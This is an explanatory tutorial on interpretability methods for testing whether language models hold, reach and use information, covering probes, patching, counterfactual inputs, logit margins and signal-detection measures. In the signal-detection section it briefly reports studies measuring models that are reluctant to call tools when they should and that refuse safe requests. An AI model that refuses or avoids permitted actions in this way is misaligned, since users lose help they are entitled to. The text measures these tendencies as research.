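# How to test whether a language model uses the information it has

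## What it means for information to be present, accessible, relevant and used

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model can hold information and still give an answer that does not reflect it, which from the outside looks the same as lacking the information. To tell the two apart, a tester has to determine separately whether the information is anywhere in the network, whether the computation behind the current answer can reach it, whether its influence depends on the question, and whether it changes the answer. Evidence on one of these points often settles none of the others.

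The information a model has is either stored or supplied. Stored information is what the model acquired in training and holds in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Supplied information is what the user gives it in the current prompt. Everyday questions tend to need both. For example, most models have stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but a user has to supply the fact that their train leaves at 6.40.

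### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) explains that such a model learns by predicting the next word of a passage. The training procedure compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. Repeating this over a vast amount of text is enough for the model to store many facts.

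Before a language model processes the prompt "The capital of France is", software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Short common words usually make one token each, so this prompt has five. A rarer word can take several; GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Each token has a position in the sequence, and the network starts by giving each position a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. The vector at one layer for one position is an internal state. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model, Gaperon, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. At that size, five tokens produce 160 internal states, or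 about 655,000 numbers.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For the last token in "The capital of France is", it assigns a weight to each token up to that point and mixes in information from each in proportion to its weight, so "France" and "capital" can contribute a lot and "The" very little. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately.

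Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "France" can take in information from "capital" but not from "is". The model predicts the next token from the last position, "is", which is the only one that can draw on the whole prompt. Whatever the network computes at "France" can therefore affect the answer only if a later attention step carries it to "is".

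At the end, a matrix turns the final vector at the last position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Suppose "Paris" gets a logit of 18 and "Lyon" gets 12. The margin is the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival, so here it is 6, and "Paris" is e⁶, or about 400, times as probable as "Lyon". Margins are useful to a tester because they can change while the top answer stays the same. The readout is the part of the computation that turns an internal state into an answer.

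### Four claims about one errand

In February 2026 a question spread on social media in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a post in which all four chat assistants recommended walking. It also cites a follow-up evaluation of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. The prompt states the distance and the goal but not the deciding fact, that the car has to be at the car wash, so the model has to supply that fact from stored knowledge.

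Information is *present*, or decodable, when an outside observer can recover it from the model's internal states under stated limits on that observer. Here the observer would try to tell from the states the prompt produces whether the errand needs the car. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that the input to a deterministic model constrains everything the model computes, so its internal states hold no information that the input lacked. The limits matter because an observer with unlimited means could work out almost anything about the errand from the prompt alone. If a simple classifier can tell from the states at layer 20 whether the errand needs the car, its success shows that little work remained for the observer.

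Information is *accessible* when the model's own processing can reach it under stated conditions, such as a given prompt or a given amount of time to reason. Information can be present without being accessible. Suppose the signal that the errand needs the car appears only in the last layer, at the word "car". A classifier can read it there, but no later attention step can carry it to the position where the model predicts the next token, so the signal cannot affect that answer.

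A claim that information is accessible should state the conditions, because access can depend on how a question is worded. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions around plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers that invite calculation. They then took the cases in which four models had noted the flaw but gone along with the plan anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the original task. Each model identified the problem and declined the plan in more than 90% of its new responses. The knowledge was therefore accessible when the models were asked about it on its own, but changing the prompt cannot show whether it was equally accessible during the original question.

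"Accessible" also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, the computation behind a particular answer can draw on the information. In the broad sense, the information is available for many tasks at once, so the model could report it, reason from it and plan with it. The broad sense needs separate tests, because a signal that affected only the choice between walking and driving would be accessible only in the narrow sense. The term is used even more loosely in the literature. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a custom of treating a classifier's accuracy as a proxy for accessibility, but under the definitions here, that accuracy is evidence of presence.

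A model *treats information as relevant* when the influence it gives that information depends on whether the question requires it. Li and colleagues test this by changing the errand from washing the car to buying a gift card at the car wash, which changes the right answer from driving to walking. A model that answered "drive" for both errands would get the original question right, and if asked, it might correctly explain that washing a car requires the car. The fact would be accessible to the model but would not help it distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues found something similar in practice when they wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the hidden constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in practically every trial where the constraint applied, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it mostly made the same choice after the edit had made it wrong. For those 19 pairs, its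 correct answers are not evidence that it took the constraint into account.

Information is *used*, or mobilised, when changing it changes the output through the model's own processing. A model can treat a fact as relevant without using it in this sense. Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) favoured "walk" over "drive" for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop at the same distances. The need for the car shifted the margin towards "drive" in every model, by between 2.0 and 10.1 on a logarithmic scale. In six of the seven, the shift was too small to stop "walk" from scoring higher at 100 metres. Those six models used the information if the output in question is the margin, but not if it is the answer, so a tester has to say which is meant before running the test.

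The same gap can appear in a model's written response, when the model states a fact but doesn't use it in its recommendation. On Wu and colleagues' questions, GLM-5.1 pointed out the flaw but still supplied the plan 44.0% of the time, and pointed out the flaw and declined 27.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected questions that models handle badly, so these rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary conversation.

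A model can use information and still give the wrong answer. In the six models that favoured walking, the preference switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. These models used the distance, because it made a difference to their output, and at 50 metres it led to the wrong answer. The distance was also irrelevant, since the errand needs the car however far away the destination is. Information can therefore be used without being relevant, so the four claims do not form a strict sequence in which each requires the one before it.

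*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) mathematically defines the difference between present and used information, for information supplied in the prompt. The prompts assign a word to a key, add filler text and a competing assignment, and then ask for the word. The information present, or available, is I(V; H), the mutual information between the right word V and the model's final internal state H, which measures how much H reduces uncertainty about V. The used information is I(V; Y), where Y is the model's choice among the candidate words. Used information can never exceed available information, and the ratio of used to available information measures how much of the available information is reflected in the choice. In one setting, on trials where a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, produced the wrong word, a linear classifier recovered the right one from H 74%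 of the time, against about 2% by chance. Used information is also distinct from correctness. If two words were equally likely to be right and a model always chose the wrong one, its answers would still reveal the right word exactly, so its used information would be one full bit.

### Four tools, and a network to check by hand

Tests of these claims rely on four tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal states. Ablation removes or neutralises part of an internal state to see how the output changes. Patching replaces an internal state with one recorded from another input or another model. Steering adds a chosen direction to an internal state to shift the output in an intended way.

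Probes observe a model, while the other three tools intervene on it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a corresponding distinction between everything an observer could decode from a representation and what later computations use. They add that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give an example in which nothing is hidden. Their network takes three digits, i, j and k, and returns the sum. In between, it computes three hidden values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so

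output = 0 × (i + j) + 1 × (i + j + k) + 0 × k.

Given the input (2, 3, 4), the model has hidden values of 5, 9 and 4, and it outputs 9. The first hidden value is i + j, the sum of the first two inputs. A probe can therefore read i + j from it correctly on all 1,000 possible inputs, which is the best possible result on a test of presence.

We can now patch in values from a second run, where the input (5, 3, 4) gives the hidden values 8, 12 and 4. Copying the 8 into the first run in place of the 5 leaves the output at 9, because the network multiplies that value by zero. Copying the 12 in place of the 9 changes the output to 12. Only the second hidden value has any effect, and the probe's perfect score on the first did not show this.

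The network does use the sum of i and j. Changing the input from (2, 3, 4) to (5, 3, 4) raises that sum from 5 to 8 and the output from 9 to 12. The sum reaches the output as part of the second hidden value, and the separate copy in the first doesn't affect the output. A test that changes the prompt can thus show that a model uses some information without showing which internal state carries it, and a probe can find a perfect copy that the model doesn't use. To show that a particular state carries the information to the answer, a tester has to change only that state.

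Trained networks show the same pattern, less cleanly. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an early transformer, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found the logical relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location the researchers examined, but patching affected the verdict as their hypothesis predicted at only a few. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a sharper difference between what probes can decode and what the model uses, in models that process nested brackets. Probes could decode how deep the nesting went, how far apart brackets lay in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to close next. Ablating the directions the probes had found for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the bracket that had to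 close next made performance collapse.

Each claim, then, calls for its own kind of observation.

| Claim | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | A probe within the stated limits recovers the information on new inputs, and does better than it does on control tasks | The probe fails, although the same method recovers comparable information that is known to be there |
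| Accessible | Under the stated conditions, the model produces the information or an answer that requires it | Under those conditions the model fails in every wording tried, although it succeeds under easier ones |
| Treated as relevant | The information moves the margin when the question calls for it, and much less when an edit removes the need | The information moves the margin equally in both versions, or in neither |
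| Used | Changing the information, in the prompt or in an internal state, changes the chosen output | The output stays the same although the change reached every copy of the information |

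## Designing inputs and measures for the test

Suppose a user gives a chat assistant a maintenance report on a broken pump, asks what caused the failure, and then complains that the model ignored the report. To test that complaint, a tester must first choose the piece of information to test, the output it should affect, and an alternative value to compare it with. Here, the information is the sentence "The inspection found a worn seal", and the output is the model's choice between "seal" and "filter". The alternative is a copy of the report in which the inspection found a clogged filter. If the model ignores the sentence, it will favour "seal" just as strongly with either version of the report.

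A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ only in the information under test. The choice of the second input determines what the pair can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" tests how the model handles the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation tests how the model handles the language. Two pump reports that differ only in their inspection dates could show whether the model uses the date, but not whether it uses the complaint about the seal.

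### Ways to change the input

A tester can swap the information for a rival value, delete it, replace it with neutral text of equal length, or reword it.

| Change | Pump report | What stays the same | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | "The inspection found a clogged filter" | Length, format, and the fact that the report gives a cause | Whether the answer follows the information |
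| Deletion | No sentence about the finding | The rest of the report | What the model answers from a shorter report with no finding |
| Neutral text | "The inspection started at nine" | Length, position and format | Which answer the model favours by default |
| Rewording | "Inspectors discovered that the seal had worn out" | The content | How far wording alone moves the answer |

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, ran versions of all four on questions about scientific papers. They compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after distillation, a form of training in which a larger model guides the smaller one's answers. Distillation raised accuracy from 49.0% to 52.4% on the original papers and from 48.7% to 51.9% on reworded ones, and most of the gain remained when the researchers inserted irrelevant text. But on papers with a swapped fact, accuracy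 fell from 44.5% to 39.2%. When the researchers deleted the evidence, the model correctly declined to answer 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0%. Without the swap and the deletion, the test would have shown only the improvement.

After a swap, a model that uses the information should give a particular new answer, so this is the most direct of these tests. A model can also drop the old answer without adopting the new one, so Xu and colleagues recorded both whether it dropped the old answer and whether it adopted the new one. Before distillation, the model kept the old answer after the swap on 20.1% of the questions it had answered correctly from the original paper. After distillation, the figure was 35.8%. These percentages cover different sets of questions, because the two versions of the model answered different questions correctly. As a share of all questions, the figure still rose from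 about 10% to about 19%, so the difference in sets doesn't fully explain the increase.

Swapping one word is rarely enough, because other words often depend on it. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) changed the gender of nouns in Spanish sentences, and making "el programador talentoso" (the talented programmer) feminine required changing all three words. Facts in a document can depend on each other in the same way. If the pump report's summary still mentions the seal, a model that answers "seal" after the swap may be relying on the summary. Xu and colleagues therefore updated every dependent mention, checked that the edited paper supported only the new answer, and reviewed the test pairs by hand. The new answer also has to be plausible. One of Amini and colleagues' swaps is grammatical but describes a man giving birth to six babies, and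 a model that resists such a claim may be drawing on stored information. Making the seal the original cause in half the reports and the filter in the other half keeps a model's preference for either answer from skewing the results.

Deleting content from an input also shortens it and can damage its form. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great". The model's answer could then change because the input is odd rather than because the information is missing. To separate these causes, *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) trains models on inputs damaged in the same way as the test inputs. Without such training, some deletions made the models' predictions worse even though they removed no usable information.

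Deleting a passage also shortens the input, and length alone can affect a model's answer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted 25,000 spaces between a short algebra problem and its question. The model repeated every condition correctly but then concluded that it could not determine the answer. Deleting one sentence changes the length far less, but the change in length could have a serious effect when the deleted passage is long. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) control for length by pairing each deletion of a key sentence with the deletion of another sentence from the same paragraph with exactly the same number of tokens.

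Replacing the information with neutral text avoids changing the input's length, provided the text is neutral. Blank space is a poor choice because it can lower accuracy far more than ordinary text does. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) measured a small model's accuracy on a set of exam questions at 59.1% with no added text, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of ordinary filler, and 36.0% with whitespace. Du and colleagues also hid the filler from the model's attention while keeping its positions. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length alone does harm. Liu disputes this because, in a retrieval task at 32,000 tokens, hidden filler lowered the score by 46 points and the same filler did not lower it when visible. Hiding text leaves long gaps in the position sequence that do not occur in training. Liu's retrieval results come from one artificial task and models of at most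 3 billion parameters, so length may matter more elsewhere, but they are a good reason to use visible text.

The neutral text must not contain a rival value either. In Liu's task, one statement that gave the queried item a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110. It is sensible to use several neutral texts and average the results, since any one may favour an answer by accident. (Irrelevant text can also be a test condition in its own right, but here it only supplies a baseline.)

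Removing an input and swapping parts of it can lead to different conclusions about the same model. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model that reads articles on clinical trials and reports which way a treatment moved an outcome. Without the article, the model scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, low enough under a rule fixed in advance to conclude that its answers depended on the text. But when the researchers swapped the treatment and the comparison treatment, which should reverse the direction, the model reversed only 67% of its answers, so it often failed to track which treatment was which.

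### Measuring the margin

The final answer is a coarse measure because it changes only when one option overtakes another. Suppose the pump reports give these invented margins for "seal" over "filter":

| Report | Margin | Probability of "seal" if only the two answers count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn seal | +2.0 | 88% | seal |
| Neutral text | +0.3 | 57% | seal |
| Clogged filter | −1.5 | 18% | filter |

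Swapping the fact moves the margin by 2.0 − (−1.5) = 3.5. The sentence raised the margin by 1.7 compared with neutral text, but the answer is "seal" in both cases because the margin was already slightly in favour of "seal" with neutral text. A tester who compared only the answers in the top two rows would wrongly conclude that the sentence had no effect. If the neutral margin had been −0.3, an effect of similar size would have changed the answer.

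When Lei and Liu deleted a key sentence and, separately, an equally long control sentence, the answer stayed the same after both deletions in 63–78% of pairs. An unchanged answer does not show that the key sentence had no influence, because a model can have a second source for the answer or guess it from stored information.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the margin rather than the probability of the right answer. Anything that raises both options' logits equally, such as a clearer hint that the answer is a pump part, leaves the margin unchanged. Probability also distorts the size of an effect, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. One weakness of the margin is that general damage to the model's processing brings all answers closer together and so shrinks a large margin. Checking each answer's logit or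 log-probability separately helps to detect this. In the pump example, the swap also pushes the margin well past zero to −1.5, which a drift towards zero would not explain.

The margin covers only the two chosen answers. Lei and Liu compare the logits of the whole vocabulary before and after an edit, and score the edit as

1 − ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of logits. Among pairs whose answers had not changed, this score was higher for the key deletion than for its control 82.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. The drop in the original answer's log-probability managed only 53.9%. The correlation score can therefore reveal an effect that an answer-based measure misses, but it doesn't show which answer the lost sentence favoured. For a claim about "seal" and "filter", the margin is easier to interpret.

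Single-token answers make the margin simple to calculate because both logits come from the same position. Free responses can fail for reasons unrelated to the information. In a logic test from *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter model gave neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of 1,200 free responses. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of how models judge who wrote a text, adds up the probabilities of each answer's spellings with and without a leading space, and averages the margin over both orders of the options. It also leaves a condition out of its main comparisons if the two answers together receive less than 30% of the probability, since a preference between two answers the model would rarely give is weak evidence. If a company does not release logits, a tester can estimate the margin by sampling. At ordinary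 sampling settings, 88 "seal" answers and 12 "filter" answers give ln(88/12), or about 2.0.

### Separating discrimination from a lean towards yes

Yes/no questions add another difficulty, because a model may favour one answer whatever the input. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of human perception, separates this lean from the ability to tell the cases apart. It treats each statement as producing some amount of evidence, and assumes that the model answers yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that get one. Sensitivity, d′, and criterion, c, are

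d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence for true and false statements, in units of its spread. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a lean towards yes.

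For example, a model that answered yes to 90% of true statements and 80% of false ones would have a d′ of about 0.44 and a c of about −1.06, since z(0.90) ≈ 1.28 and z(0.80) ≈ 0.84. It would discriminate poorly and lean strongly towards yes. With equal numbers of true and false statements, its accuracy would be 55%. Moving the threshold to the midpoint would raise that only to about 59%, so the main problem is poor discrimination.

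Two models can have similar accuracy but fail in opposite ways. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two models on a test of when to call a software tool. The models' accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The choice of measure can also change whether a model seems to have an ability. Millière describes a study in which versions of GPT-3 judged whether single sentences were grammatical. Their accuracy was low, and they tended to answer yes. Other researchers put the same sentences in matched pairs and compared the probabilities that language models gave them. On this measure, the models scored at or near the maximum for most of the constructions.

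When a hit or false-alarm rate is exactly 0 or 1, its z-score is infinite. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to the number of trials, so 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this correction to refusals, with refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

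The formulas also assume that the evidence for true and false statements is equally spread out. If it isn't, a d′ calculated from one pair of rates can vary with the threshold. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption in three models over 168,000 trials and found clearly unequal spreads. The AUC, calculated from the margins, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher margin for yes than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC can be high even in a model that answers yes every time, as Villuri and colleagues found in one small model. Laubrock converts it to the scale of d′ by multiplying z(AUC) by √2.

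A model may also favour a particular word rather than a particular decision. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models tended to answer "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement. Dong and colleagues separate reluctance to act from preference for the word "no" by also asking the reverse question, such as whether using a tool is a mistake. If t is the reluctance and b is the word preference, the normal question measures t + b and the reversed one t − b. Hypothetical results of +4 and −3 would give t = 0.5 and b = 3.5, so almost all of the apparent caution would be a preference for the word "no". Four of the 16 models they tested fitted that pattern, and the other 12 remained reluctant to act after the correction.

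### Building items that test the right thing

Scores like these depend on the answer key, so the right answer should follow from a rule where possible. Dong and colleagues ask whether a tool would help in a given situation, which they represent as a number v with the goal at zero. If a tool changes v by e, its benefit is |v| − |v + e|. In a very dry room (v = −2), a humidifier that adds 2 has a benefit of 2, so the answer is yes. An industrial dehumidifier that subtracts 3 has a benefit of 2 − 5 = −3, so the answer is no. Both answers reverse in a dangerously wet room. Every question in the set requires the same knowledge about the tools, and the answer depends on the room. A model that ignores the room gives a tool the same margin in both rooms. A model that uses the room but leans towards yes may accept the humidifier in both, but it gives a higher margin in the dry one. The rule is exact,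 but its inputs come from language models that rated each tool's strength, and a model from outside the project exactly matched only two in three of those ratings.

The wrong option must also not be recognisable from its wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) cites earlier work in which models saw only the options of multiple-choice questions and still did better than always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 cases. The basic check is to remove the information and see whether performance falls to chance, as *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) does with the background text of each item. Villuri and colleagues built a stricter version, in which a character moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. Every wrong position is the correct one for another path, and a classifier that saw only the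 positions scored exactly 0.500. In their logic questions, most wrong conclusions differed from the right one by a single edit, but word overlap alone still separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.759. A model's score on those questions should therefore be compared with that figure rather than with chance.

A result may also hold only for a particular sentence pattern. To check for this, Villuri and colleagues fit their classifiers on 29 logical structures and test them on a thirtieth, holding out each structure in turn. A threshold or prompt that the tester has tuned should also be tested on structures that weren't used to tune it. Templates give tight control but cover a narrow range of language, so Amini and colleagues edit naturally occurring sentences instead.

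Items from the same source are not independent. Laubrock's 103 newspaper segments came from only 14 articles, and if one article is easy, all its segments may be easy. Resampling whole sources accounts for this. Each resample of Laubrock's data would draw 14 articles at random with replacement, keep all their segments, and recalculate the result. After a thousand or more resamples, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval. Xu and colleagues resampled by source paper. Distillation had lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on swapped papers and raised it by 3.4 on the originals, a difference of −8.7 points, with an interval from −12.4 to −5.1.

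### Checking that the model can do the task

A model that gives the wrong answer may be unable to do the task even when the information is pointed out. A capability check tests this, for example with a prompt that contains only the inspection sentence followed by the question. If the model still fails, its original error isn't evidence that it ignored the report. If it answers 70% of the short prompts correctly, 70% is a better benchmark than 100% for its score on the full reports.

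Du and colleagues checked both whether the model could solve the problems and whether it could find the information. When they extended exam questions to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Neither a lack of ability nor a failure to locate the text can explain most of that loss. They asked for the recitation in a separate run because reciting the evidence before answering can improve accuracy. GPT-4o's score on a long-context test rose by up to 4% when it repeated the relevant text first.

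Pointing the sentence out also tells the model that it matters, so passing this check does not show that the model would have picked the sentence out of the full report unaided. The rival needs the same check, because a model that answers "seal" even when its whole input is "The inspection found a clogged filter" will fail the swap no matter how it treats the rest of the report.

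## Testing whether information is present in internal states

Suppose the model passes the capability check but still answers "filter" when the full report mentions a worn seal. This may be because the finding never reached the position where the model predicts its answer. A tester can check this by recording the internal states at that position and fitting a probe to predict, from those states alone, whether the report said "seal" or "filter".

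### Fitting a linear probe

The tester prepares, say, 6,000 reports, half with each finding, runs the model on all of them, and saves the internal state at one layer and position, such as layer 20 at the last token. Each state is a vector h, with 4,096 numbers in a model like Gaperon. The label y is 1 for a worn seal and 0 for a clogged filter. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, estimates the probability of a worn seal as

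p(y = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))).

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of those numbers multiplied by their weights, and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that maximize the probability of the correct labels. The weights w define a direction in the space of internal states, and the probe outputs "seal" when a state lies far enough along it. For a property with more than two values, the probe has separate weights for each value, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

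Accuracy on the training reports is very weak evidence that the states contain the information. With 4,096 numbers per state, a linear probe can almost always fit 4,000 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Useful evidence comes from the probe's accuracy on new reports, preferably ones with sentence structures that do not occur in the training set.

The tester also has to choose the layer without looking at the test items. On 100 balanced test items, a probe that has learned nothing scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a tester tried 32 layers and their scores were independent, the best score would average about 60% by chance. Scores from neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on part of the training data avoids this inflation.

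The choice of layer can still go wrong. Sion tested whether a model that chooses between two routes also represents the route it rejects. Sion first chose the layer where the probe read the rejected route best, but scores were close to chance at every layer, so the choice was nearly arbitrary. There, the probe could name the first stop on the route the model had taken only 40% of the time, compared with 75% at another layer. Sion then collected more data and chose the layer by the probe's accuracy on this easier question.

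### Why the observer needs a limit

A deterministic model's internal states hold no information that its prompt lacked. Information theory expresses this as the data-processing inequality. If X is the prompt, t(X) is anything computed from it, and Y is the property of interest, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information. Processing can lose information about Y but cannot create it. Judged by mutual information, then, no layer can improve on the prompt, and the measure can't show what the model's computation has achieved.

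What computation can do is make information easier to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages from an opponent. Decrypting them adds no mutual information with the opponent's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the decrypted text. They therefore define *usable information*, or V-information, relative to a set V of prediction rules available to the observer:

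Hᵥ(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any rule f in V can achieve

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X).

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct value y after seeing x, and Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest average for rules that ignore x. Usable information is how much x improves this observer's predictions, in bits. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, so a later layer can contain more usable information than the prompt.

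For example, suppose two inspectors each blame either the seal (+1) or the filter (−1), all four combinations are equally common, and the property is whether the inspectors agree. The two numbers together determine the property, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. But logistic regression can only add up a separate contribution from each number, and neither verdict alone makes agreement more likely. Its best prediction is 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. If a layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 when the inspectors agree and −1 when they don't. A linear probe can then predict agreement from the product, and the usable information is 1 bit.

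A probe's loss on new examples can be used to estimate how much information it can extract from the state. With balanced labels, predicting 50% every time gives a loss of 1 bit per report. If a linear probe's average loss is 0.3 bits, it can extract about 0.7 bits from the state. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the figure can be negative for a single report, because ignoring the input would sometimes have given a better prediction.

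A claim that information is present should name the observer, layer and position, as in "a linear probe can read the finding from the last token at layer 20", because a different observer might get a different result. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information in total but little that is usable. Linear probes are a reasonable default because the parts of a transformer layer begin by multiplying the state by a matrix, so a linear probe roughly shows what the next layer could extract in one step.

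### What the controls rule out

Even with a stated observer and a proper test set, a high score can have several explanations.

| Control | Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The same probe on random labels, one for each word | The probe memorised a label for each word |
| Description length | The bits needed to transmit the real labels and the random ones | The probe succeeded only through a large classifier or a lot of data |
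| Untrained model | The same probe on a network with random weights | The words of the input are enough, and the model's training added nothing |
| Text-only baseline | A classifier that sees the prompt but no internal states | The property is easy to read from the wording |
| Reconstruction baseline | A rule that infers the property from something else, such as the model's choice | The probe read that other thing, and the property follows from it |

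Early probing studies tended to treat high accuracy as evidence that a model had learned a property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that this could be misleading. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model built on an older design than the transformer, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. Their control task gives each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising one for each word. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

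A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This probe could memorise almost any labelling, so its high accuracy on the real labels was weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not improve selectivity.

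*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that there is no good reason to penalise memorisation, and recommends more complex probes because their higher accuracy leaves less room to misjudge what a model has learned. A second objection is that the probe may not be the only explanation for success on random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that extracts labels through prompts scored 74.48% on such a control task, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective method in the comparison. A state at the word "cat" usually identifies the word, so the state supplies much of what the control task requires. Low selectivity therefore leaves memorisation as a possible explanation for a probe's accuracy, but does not show that the property is absent. A tester can check for memorisation by testing the probe on words that were not in its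 training data.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of learning in the score. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the internal states, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first block of t₁ labels with a code that treats all K possible labels as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block, and they retrain it after each block. The better the probe predicts a label, the fewer bits that label costs. The total is

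L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ),

where the sum covers every label after the first block. With two possible findings, the first 10 labels cost 10 bits. If the probe then gives each of the next 90 correct labels a probability of 0.9, they cost about 14 bits, for a total of 24. If the states have no connection with the labels, the total is about 100.

On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on the real parts of speech and 91.9% on the random labels. These accuracies differ by only 5.6 percentage points, but the description length was more than five times as long for the random labels (515 kilobits) as for the real ones (96 kilobits). A second method, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, gave 470 kilobits for the random labels and 85 for the real ones.

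Running the same probe on an untrained model tests whether the model's training made any difference. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word vectors and compared it with ELMo's second contextual layer. A linear probe's accuracy was almost the same on both, at 96.3% for the untrained network and 96.6% for ELMo. Its selectivity differed more, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe relied much less on the identity of each word when it was applied to ELMo's states.

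A more targeted comparison keeps the trained model and changes what the probe has to learn. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave the start, the finish and the actions, but not the positions in between. A probe that predicts those positions might be learning to work them out from the actions, so they compared it with a probe trained to predict where the robot would have been if the actions had different meanings. If these alternative positions are no harder to learn, a better score on the real ones suggests that the difference comes from what the language model learned. They found evidence that the model represented the real positions.

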